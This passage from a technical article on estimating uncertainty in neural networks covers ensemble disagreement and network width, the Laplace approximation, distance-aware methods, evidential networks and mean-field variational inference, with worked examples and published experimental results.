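$$\mathrm{Var}[h_D(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

where $h_D$ is a member with $D$ features and $h_\infty$ is the infinitely wide model. In other words, disagreement is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if someone made it infinitely wide.

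A quantity can have this meaning and still track epistemic uncertainty. When the features behave like Gaussian variables, it does:

$$\mathrm{Var}[h_D(x)]=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

The factor $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, and the other factor is the same for every input. Disagreement therefore ranks inputs correctly, but its size depends on the width. With six examples, doubling the width from 200 features to 400 roughly halves the disagreement, although the data are the same.

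Real features are not Gaussian, and with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the variance across members had a substantially different shape from the Gaussian process variance. Even the ranking of inputs by uncertainty was therefore unreliable. Dern and colleagues conclude that ensemble variance in overparameterised models has no general frequentist or Bayesian meaning. They prove the exact equivalence for models without a weight penalty and show that a small penalty changes it only slightly.

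Their experiments with ordinary neural networks were closer to practice. On 12,000 examples of Californian house prices, ensembles of networks with layers of 256 units had about the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. This result supports the claim about averaged predictions, but comparing errors does not test whether disagreement identifies the houses with uncertain prices.

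Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, did examine disagreement on individual images. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which splits like entropy:

$$U(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m)+\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(k)\big]$$

The last term is the disagreement. For example, if one member gives a class a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, each member's prediction has an uncertainty of 0.18. The average of their predictions has an uncertainty of 0.50, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.32.

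The researchers trained ensembles of five networks, using ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on familiar and shifted images. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found. But when they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, the differences in disagreement between familiar and shifted images were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen under shift because the members had become less certain, so it added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

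Exact Bayesian inference behaved differently in a comparison by the same researchers, with higher variance on shifted data even after they controlled for observation noise. They take this as evidence that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, although an ensemble may still approximate the model average.

All the shifted images belonged to the same classes as the training data. Some were new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, some came from a different source, and some had added blur or fog. The finding therefore doesn't show whether disagreement would help with images outside those classes, such as tree bark shown to a clothing classifier.

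Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what they would expect from two ensembles or two single networks of matched performance. A second comparison, with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design, gave a similar result.

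The last term of the formula above, the disagreement, equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on its members' average. If a wider network improves on the same images as the ensemble does, then disagreement also predicts the gain from extra capacity, consistent with the theory for random features.

Similarly, accuracy on the original test set largely predicted accuracy on shifted images across 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Ensembles followed nearly the same relationship, so an ensemble was more accurate on shifted images than its members, but only by about as much as its higher accuracy on the original test set would predict. The same was true of NLL and the Brier score, and combining networks of different designs did not help.

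Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, since it can be difficult to find a single larger network that does as well. For someone who needs only good probabilities, the choice depends on computation and convenience. A single larger network does not provide a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but in these experiments the ensemble's disagreement added little information beyond the uncertainty of its individual members.

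### Disagreement in wider networks

If disagreement reflects a lack of capacity, it should shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with a case in which the decline is certain. Suppose an analyst divides a large ensemble into groups and treats each group's average as a single member. The total disagreement then splits as follows:

$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between groups}}+I_{\text{within groups}}$$

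As the groups grow, their averages approach the same prediction, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups, and the group averages alone do not show it.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in groupings that ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. He used the disagreement between groups to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. As the groups grew, disagreement fell and its AUROC declined modestly. Kirsch notes that the decline was large enough to cancel the advantage of the best methods over simple baselines. The average of all 24 networks is the same in every grouping, so the decline came entirely from what he counted as a member.

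Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network contains something like a group of smaller networks and averages their outputs internally. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To look for the effect, he trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers and widened the hidden layers, which began with 64 and 32 units. Accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%.

| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC from disagreement | AUROC from total entropy |
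|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

From the narrowest networks to the widest, disagreement on clothing fell by half, although none of these classifiers had seen clothing in training. Disagreement on digits fell by a factor of four, and disagreement became slightly better at telling the two apart. Total entropy was slightly better than disagreement at every width. A disagreement threshold of 0.15 would flag a typical clothing picture for the narrowest networks and accept it for the widest, so thresholds need refitting whenever the architecture changes. The results also depend on the data. Kirsch cites an earlier study in which detection became much worse with width for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

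As further evidence for his hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different rows and columns of its weight matrices. Together they recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble. But the procedure rewarded the ten selections for being different, so some of that disagreement may come from the extraction. Kirsch says the result is consistent with internal averaging but doesn't prove it.

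His account also connects the decline to the neural tangent kernel, and he writes that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from every random start. The closed form of He and colleagues contradicts this for ordinary networks, because the starting function $f_0$ differs between members and training removes those differences only at the training inputs. In the example with one training point, the infinitely wide ensemble still had a variance of 0.65 at 60 degrees.

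Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain when each statement is true. In a network of finite width, the random start affects training in two ways. It determines the starting function, and it also slightly changes the kernel, so members correct their errors differently. For hidden layers of width $h$, the variance is approximately

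$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx V_{\text{start}}(x)+\frac{V_{\text{kernel}}(x)}{h}$$

where the second term collects everything that involves variation in the kernel. That term disappears as the network widens, but the first does not. Kirsch's statement becomes correct if one subtracts each network's starting function from its output, because only the kernel term then remains.

This also limits how far the random-feature theory applies. The theory assumes output weights that start at zero, so every ensemble member starts as the same function. All of the disagreement then comes from the features, which is why it vanishes with width. In an ordinary network, part of the disagreement would remain however wide the network became, so that part can't measure the effect of added width. Kirsch's figures for clothing are compatible with this, since they stop falling between ×32 and ×128, but his networks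 were trained on cross-entropy with dropout, which the theory doesn't cover.

Kobayashi and colleagues built ensembles that isolate each source. They kept only the kernel's variation by subtracting the starting function. They isolated the starting function's variation by giving all members the same starting weights and adding a different untrained network to each. The table shows the AUROC of the variance across members after training on 1,000 images.

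| Source of disagreement | Digits against clothing | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (ordinary ensemble) | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Starting function only | 0.978 | 0.509 | 0.758 |
| Kernel only | 0.937 | 0.562 | 0.691 |

Neither source was better in every test. The ordinary ensemble was hardly better than chance on house numbers, and removing the starting function helped there but hurt on photographs of scenes. With a much larger network trained on all of CIFAR-10, removing it improved detection on most of the unfamiliar data sets. A choice unrelated to the data can therefore change which inputs an ensemble treats as unfamiliar. Kobayashi and colleagues do not offer a rule for choosing in advance.

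Disagreement can also collapse in networks of standard size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* found that independently trained graph networks converge to very similar functions. These networks repeatedly average information over neighbouring nodes, which limits how much the members can differ. Under distribution shift their errors grew, but the members kept agreeing and the ensemble improved NLL by less than 3%. On traffic-sensor data, a Gaussian process designed for graphs gave much higher epistemic uncertainty and a better NLL. The ensemble's low disagreement came from the design of the networks, so it was not evidence that the data had determined the prediction.

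## Get uncertainty from one trained network

An ensemble requires several training runs, but an analyst may have only one trained network, perhaps somebody else's. The Laplace approximation estimates its uncertainty from the shape of the loss around the final weights. The data determine the weights closely if a small change to them raises the loss steeply, but if the loss stays flat, many settings fit about equally well and the prediction should account for all of them.

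### The Laplace approximation

The penalised loss, summed over the training examples, is the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. Near its minimum, this loss is approximately quadratic, and a density whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation therefore replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate $\hat w$. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) describes the procedure and provides a software library for it.

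1. Train the network with weight decay to the MAP estimate.
2. Compute the curvature of the loss there.
3. Choose which weights to treat as uncertain, and how much of the curvature matrix to keep.
4. Set the prior precision $\lambda$, which is one divided by the prior variance.
5. Predict with a version of the network that is linear in its weights.

The exact curvature matrix, the Hessian, can curve downwards in some directions where training stops, and then no valid Gaussian results. Most implementations use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix instead, which never curves downwards:

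$$G=\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n,\qquad \Sigma=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $J_n$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $n$ with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. With two classes and a predicted probability $p$, $\Lambda_n$ is $p(1-p)$. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian over the weights.

The analyst can choose $\lambda$ by its loss on validation data, or without any validation data by maximising an estimate of the probability of the training labels. For $P$ weights, this estimate is

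$$\log p(D\mid\lambda)\approx\log p(D\mid\hat w)-\frac\lambda2\lVert\hat w\rVert^2-\frac12\log\frac{\det(G+\lambda I)}{\lambda^P}$$

The last term compares the posterior's volume with the prior's, so it penalises a prior much wider than the data support.

For prediction, the network is replaced by its tangent at $\hat w$:

$$f(x,w)\approx f(x,\hat w)+J(x)(w-\hat w)$$

The output for an input $x$ is then Gaussian, with mean $m=f(x,\hat w)$ and variance $v=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$. In regression, adding the noise variance to $v$ completes the prediction. With two classes, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

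$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

With more classes, each logit has its own variance and is divided by its own divisor before the softmax. This resembles temperature scaling, except that the temperature depends on the input, so two inputs with the same logits can get different confidence.

For the earlier classifier with one weight and a single positive example, the MAP estimate gives the example a probability of 60%. The curvature there is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, so the variance of the weight is $1/1.24\approx0.81$. The formula then gives 59% at $x=1$ and 67% at $x=10$, the same as exact averaging to the nearest percentage point.

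The method works less well if training has gone far past the MAP estimate, because a Gaussian around an overconfident solution can be overconfident too. Without a penalty, the weight in that example eventually reached 9.21. The curvature there is only 0.0001, so the variance is about 1, and Laplace gives 99.96% at $x=1$.

### How much of the curvature to keep

A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. The diagonal form ignores all interactions between weights. The Kronecker-factored form keeps interactions within each layer but builds them from two smaller matrices. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, these hold 2 million numbers, compared with 1 million for the diagonal form. Last-layer Laplace treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The outputs are linear in those weights, so the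 tangent is exact.

The earlier two-weight model shows what these simplifications can lose. Suppose its one training example, at $(1,1)$, has measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior has unit variance.

| Curvature used | Standard deviation at $(1,1)$ | Standard deviation at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Diagonal only | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Second weight only, first fixed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

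The example determines the sum of the two weights, and changing either weight alone changes that sum. The diagonal form therefore treats both weights as closely determined and misses nearly all the uncertainty at $(1,-1)$. Fixing the first weight has the same effect.

Fixing some of the weights can never raise the variance above that of the full Laplace approximation. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) measures how much of this variance different subsets of the weights preserve. On one regression data set, two new selection methods, one based on gradients and the other on greedy search, quickly approached the full approximation as the subset grew. Choosing the last weights, or choosing by a diagonal approximation, helped much less.

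Daxberger and colleagues found that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain usually gave better predictions than treating all the weights as uncertain, because the all-weight version tended to underfit. They also found the diagonal form much worse than the Kronecker-factored one. As a default, they recommend applying a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the last layer of a trained network.

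### Confidence far from the data

If a classifier's logit is $wx$ and the weight $w$ has a posterior mean of 2 and a posterior standard deviation of 1, then the logit at input $x$ has mean $2x$ and variance $x^2$.

| Input $x$ | Point estimate | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Limit as $x$ grows | 1 | 0.96 |

The mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to $x$, so the corrected logit levels off at $2/\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx3.19$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96. Exact averaging levels off at 0.977, the probability that the weight is positive. Neither probability approaches 0.5, because almost all the plausible weights agree on the input's class however far away it is. If the weight's standard deviation were 4 instead of 1, both probabilities would level off at about 0.69.

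Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove a general version of this result for classifiers with two classes. If the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then confidence along any ray away from the origin has a limit of at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

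where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance in any direction. The one-weight example reaches this bound exactly. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers. Unlike the limit that Hein and colleagues found for a single ReLU network, the bound is below 1, but it can be very close to 1 if the posterior is narrow.

A wider prior lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues note that neither the training data nor ordinary validation data show how the network behaves far from that data. They therefore chose the prior variance to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on images of random noise.

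They tested the bound on pairs of easily confused classes. For a pair from CIFAR-10, the Laplace correction lowered average confidence on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100 from 98.9% to 50.6%. It also lowered confidence on familiar photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%. Temperature scaling gave 90.5% on those photographs, which suggests that the Laplace version was underconfident on them. With two classes the correction never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stayed the same.

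Further tests used networks with ten classes and multiplied the noise by 2,000.

| Test | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Kronecker-factored, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Confidence on house numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
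| Confidence on enlarged noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| Confidence of a digit classifier on enlarged noise | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

Last-layer Laplace greatly reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise but barely changed the digit classifier's. On house numbers, a more realistic test than enlarged noise, the Laplace versions lowered confidence but didn't make it much better at separating house numbers from the kind of images the network was trained on. Temperature scaling separated them nearly as well. Last-layer Laplace did add little computing time. It took 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer version, which averaged 20 sampled networks.

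### Laplace and ensembles in 2021

Daxberger and colleagues compared Laplace with several other methods. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the results over several sets of unfamiliar images.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Default last-layer Laplace | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, version chosen for robustness | 55.7% | 0.924 |
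| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |

Both Laplace versions lowered confidence but ranked familiar and unfamiliar images almost exactly as the ordinary network did. The ensemble lowered confidence less than the more robust Laplace version but ranked the images better. The default Laplace version, however, had the lowest ECE on familiar images of all the methods compared, kept the original network's accuracy, and added almost no computation to training or prediction.

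They also tested five data sets with realistic shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new users. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the ordinary networks and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling. It is therefore a sensible addition to an existing network, although these results give little reason to prefer it to temperature scaling for calibration alone.

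An analyst who already has an ensemble can apply the Laplace approximation to every member. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) fits a Gaussian around each network's last-layer weights and averages the networks' predictions. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.917 for one ordinary network, 0.936 for one network with Laplace, 0.954 for a plain ensemble and 0.962 for the combination. Most of the improvement came from training several networks separately, and the Gaussians added a little more. The paper also extends the theory of bounded confidence to more than two classes.

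### Different weights, same function

The small network $f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$ computes the same function with weights $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$, $(2,0.5)$ and $(10,0.1)$, because multiplying $w_2$ by any positive number and dividing $w_1$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses this network to show why a Gaussian over the weights is a poor description of uncertainty about the function.

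Suppose the MAP estimate is $(1,1)$, the prior has unit variance, and the data determine the slope $w_1w_2$ to within about 0.1. The weights $(2,0.5)$ fit the data equally well. Under the exact posterior, their density is 32% of the density at $(1,1)$, only because the prior favours shorter weight vectors. Under the Laplace approximation, the ratio is about two in a million, because the Gaussian extends along a straight line while the weights that fit equally well lie on a curve.

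The Gaussian also gives fairly high density to weights that fit the data badly. Moving from $(1,1)$ along the direction $(1,-1)$ leaves the slope unchanged to first order, so only the prior limits the spread in that direction. At $(1.71,0.29)$, one standard deviation away, the slope is 0.5, which is too far from 1 to fit the data.

Step 5 of the procedure uses the tangent because, as Roy and colleagues show, it removes this error on the training data. In the example, the tangent predicts a slope of $1+0.71-0.71=1$ for the sampled weights, which agrees with the data. Putting sampled weights into the original network instead can make its predictions very inaccurate.

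| Accuracy on new images | Sampled weights in the original network | Tangent | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The last column shows the paper's own remedy. It moves the weights in many small random steps rather than one jump, and recomputes the curvature after each step so the path can follow the bends in the loss. It keeps only directions that change predictions on the training data. In the two-weight model, that rule would leave no uncertainty at $(1,-1)$, because moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the prediction on the training example. On real images, the method still detected unfamiliar inputs better than the tangent did, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.854 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

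Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, keeps the opposite directions, using a posterior with unit variance in every direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order and no variance in the others. To draw from it, one samples a Gaussian vector and removes the part that would change those predictions. In the two-weight model with noiseless data and a unit prior, this posterior gives exactly the Bayesian standard deviation of 1.41 at $(1,-1)$.

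For a large network, the matrix that performs this removal is too big to store. But a direction leaves all training predictions unchanged only if it does so for every mini-batch, so an algorithm can remove the part that changes each batch's predictions, one batch at a time, and repeat until the result settles. Hauberg (2026), in the lecture *Bayesian deep learning*, reports that this works on an image classifier with 28 million weights, improving detection of unfamiliar images without hurting performance on familiar ones. But he also says "we currently do not recommend our own stuff", and that the diffusion method takes too much computation to be worth it.

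The uncertainty computed from the tangent can also depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the optimiser returned. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, prove that the prior precision chosen from the training data differs between these sets. For the same small network, with one observation at $x=1$ and a noise variance of 1, their formula selects a precision of 0.41 for weights $(1,1)$ and 0.01 for $(10,0.1)$. The variance of the output at $x=1$ is then 0.83 for the first set and 1.00 for the second, although both networks compute the same function.

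Pal and Rai rescale each hidden unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian, so that all rescaled versions of a network give the same prior precision and predictive variance. Training to an exact minimum with weight decay would already select the balanced version, because it has the smallest penalty, but a downloaded network may be far from balanced. The rescaling doesn't straighten the curve of equivalent weights, so the tangent is still necessary.

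### Measuring distance in feature space

Last-layer Laplace, like an ensemble of heads on a shared trunk, gives a blurred coat and a piece of bark the same prediction and uncertainty if both have the same features. Distance-aware methods are designed to prevent this by training the network to give unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar features. They need only one network and roughly one pass per input.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance is small near the training features and grows away from them. By default, SNGP uses this variance to correct the logits, with a formula like the one for the Laplace approximation. If the kernel fades with distance, the mean of the process also returns to zero far from the data, so confidence can fall to chance level.

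To keep distances meaningful, SNGP limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c<1$, then the block's output $h(x)=x+g(x)$ satisfies

$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le(1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Two different inputs therefore cannot become identical inside the block, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.9$, it allows ten blocks to shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. It also applies to distances between lists of pixel values, which may have little to do with whether two pictures show the same kind of object.

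Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits one Gaussian per class to the features $\phi(x)$ of the training images and uses the resulting density as its measure of familiarity:

$$q(x)=\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathcal N\big(\phi(x);\,\mu_k,S_k\big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data. A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. A related method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), measures the distance from the features to the centre of each class.

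All these methods fail when the network maps a novel input onto familiar features. Suppose a network has learned the single feature $x_1+x_2$, which is enough to fit the training example at $(1,1)$. The new input $(3,-1)$ has the same feature value, 2, as the training example. In the two-weight model with a unit prior, the correct standard deviation at the new input is 2.83, but any method that uses only this feature gives the same uncertainty as at $(1,1)$. Training on class labels does little to preserve information that doesn't help separate the training classes, even if that information would show that bark is unfamiliar.

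Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with a Gaussian process in the last layer but no constraint to preserve distances. When trained on CIFAR-10, the network distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.986, better than last-layer Laplace. When trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 0.631, compared with 0.804 for Laplace. After training on CIFAR-10, its confidence on enlarged noise was 56.5%, far above the 10% of a uniform prediction over ten classes.

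Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP as comparable to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using little more computation than a single network. They also cite evidence that distance-aware methods are sensitive to the architecture and training settings. An analyst should therefore test these methods on unfamiliar inputs that superficially resemble the training data, since random noise may be easy to detect even with poor features.

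### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

An evidential network is designed to learn its epistemic uncertainty directly. It outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, instead of one probability per class. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the total of these numbers, and the total indicates how much evidence supports the prediction. With two classes, the outputs $(2,2)$ and $(200,200)$ both predict 50%, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.22 for the first and 0.025 for the second.

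The total is hard to train. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that minimising a loss on observed labels cannot train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. A proper scoring rule works for ordinary probabilities because the labels are draws from the true distribution, so predicting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss. The data contain no such draws for a distribution over probabilities, because each input has a single fixed true probability and only labels are observed.

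One proposed loss averages the ordinary loss over probabilities drawn from the network's distribution $Q$. For cross-entropy and the Brier score, concentrating $Q$ on its mean never increases this average. For example, if a network has no information about a coin and spreads $Q$ evenly between 0 and 1, its average cross-entropy on a toss is 1. Putting all of $Q$ on 0.5, which represents certainty that the coin is fair, lowers the loss to 0.69. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best $Q$ under this loss represents complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

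Evidential methods therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution $Q_0$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big(\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,y_n)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)\Big)$$

For coin tosses with cross-entropy and a fraction $r$ of heads, the exact minimiser is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+r/\beta$ and $1+(1-r)/\beta$, which don't depend on the number of tosses $N$. With $\beta=0.1$ and 70% heads, the standard deviation is 0.13. That is the Bayesian answer for ten tosses, but the network's uncertainty would be the same after a million. Setting $\beta=1/N$ restores the Bayesian answer, but the analyst then has to supply the amount of evidence instead of getting it from the network.

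Bengs and colleagues prove results of this kind for general loss functions. They require that uncertainty shrink as data accumulate, which fails if the penalty is too weak, and that $Q$ eventually concentrate on the true probability, which fails if the penalty is too strong. Their theorems do not rule out a possible range of penalties in between, although Bengs and colleagues expect tighter proofs to narrow it.

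In their simulations with the Brier score, more data reduced the reported uncertainty at moderate penalties, but the amount of uncertainty depended heavily on the penalty. The entropy of $Q$ was 4.87 bits both after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin with a penalty strength of 0.1 and after 100,000 tosses with a strength of 10. One can therefore infer little about the amount of data from that entropy without knowing the penalty.

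The Laplace approximation avoids this problem because it puts a single prior on the weights and adds up the curvature over all examples, so its Gaussian narrows as data accumulate. The prior still affects its uncertainty, but this effect fades in directions that the data determine.

Evidential networks could get the missing information from a source other than the labels. Prior networks, which also output a Dirichlet distribution, train on additional examples of unfamiliar inputs and learn to give those a flat distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this works only as well as those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Posterior networks instead estimate how common an input's features were in the training data and reduce the evidence where they were rare. This gives a count of relevant examples, which the label loss does not provide, but the count is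 wrong if bark has the same features as a coat.

Another possible reply is that a user may need only a ranking. Bengs and colleagues show that the reported amount of uncertainty is arbitrary, which matters if a decision depends on its size. An evidential network could still give bark a lower total than a coat, but only a test on such inputs can establish whether it does.

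## Learn or sample a distribution over the weights

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and estimates how much its weights could have differed. Variational inference instead learns a distribution over the weights during training. Sampling methods draw weight settings from the posterior without assuming a shape for it, which can take far more computation.

### Variational inference

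In the most common version, mean-field variational inference, every weight has its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, independent of all the others. Together they form an approximate posterior $q(w)$. Training maximises the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term measures how well weights drawn from $q$ fit the data on average, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. The bound equals $\log p(D)$ minus the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D))$. Since $\log p(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, maximising the bound brings $q$ as close to the posterior as independent Gaussians can get.

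Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes the standard training algorithm, Bayes by Backprop:

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set $w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, with $\sigma_i=\ln(1+e^{\rho_i})$ so that it stays positive.
3. Estimate the bound with these weights, using a mini-batch for the data term.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$, take a step, and repeat.

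Once $\varepsilon_i$ has been drawn, $w_i$ is a function of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ with derivatives 1 and $\varepsilon_i$, so gradients can be computed as usual. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from several sets of weights drawn from $q$. The method stores two numbers per weight, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, instead of one.

The divergence in this objective averages over $q$, so it is very large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but small if $q$ misses part of the posterior. As a result, $q$ tends to be too narrow. In the two-weight model with one example at $(1,1)$, the posterior is long and thin along a diagonal, and two independent Gaussians must be narrow to keep probability out of the improbable regions on either side. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, they give the same result as the diagonal Laplace approximation, a standard deviation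 of 0.14 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The exact values are 0.10 and 1.41, respectively.

Mean-field inference therefore misses nearly all the uncertainty at $(1,-1)$, but overestimates the standard deviation at the training input. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in linear regression with a prior of equal variance in every direction, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact variance. They also prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly 1 over the main directions of the posterior. In the example, the ratios are 1.99 and 0.01.

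With many weights, the mean-field approximation can greatly overestimate the variance near the data. Suppose the training input has 10,000 equal entries and Euclidean length 1, with the same noise and a unit-variance prior. The exact variance at that input falls from 1 to 0.01, but the mean-field variance falls only to 0.99, because each weight alone has almost no effect on the output.

Chang notes that mean-field inference in deep networks gives poor uncertainty estimates between separate clusters of data. The method's gradients also become noisy in large networks. If a million weights each have standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical draw lies about $1000\sigma$ from the mean, so the sampled networks may behave quite differently from the network at the mean.

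A distribution over all the weights can give worse predictions than a point estimate. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2023), Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues trained a large image classifier with mean-field distributions over different parts of the network.

| Weights with a distribution | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
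| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| First layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

"Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need to Be Fully Stochastic?" found no consistent benefit from treating every weight as uncertain in any of the four types of inference it tested. Anyone using Bayes by Backprop on a large network should therefore try a distribution over a few layers first.

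### Faster variational optimisers

Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) makes variational training about as fast as ordinary training. At each step it draws weights $w$ from $q$, computes the ordinary mini-batch gradient $g$ there, and estimates the curvature of the loss in each weight:

$$\hat h=\frac{g\,(w-\mu)}{\sigma^2}$$

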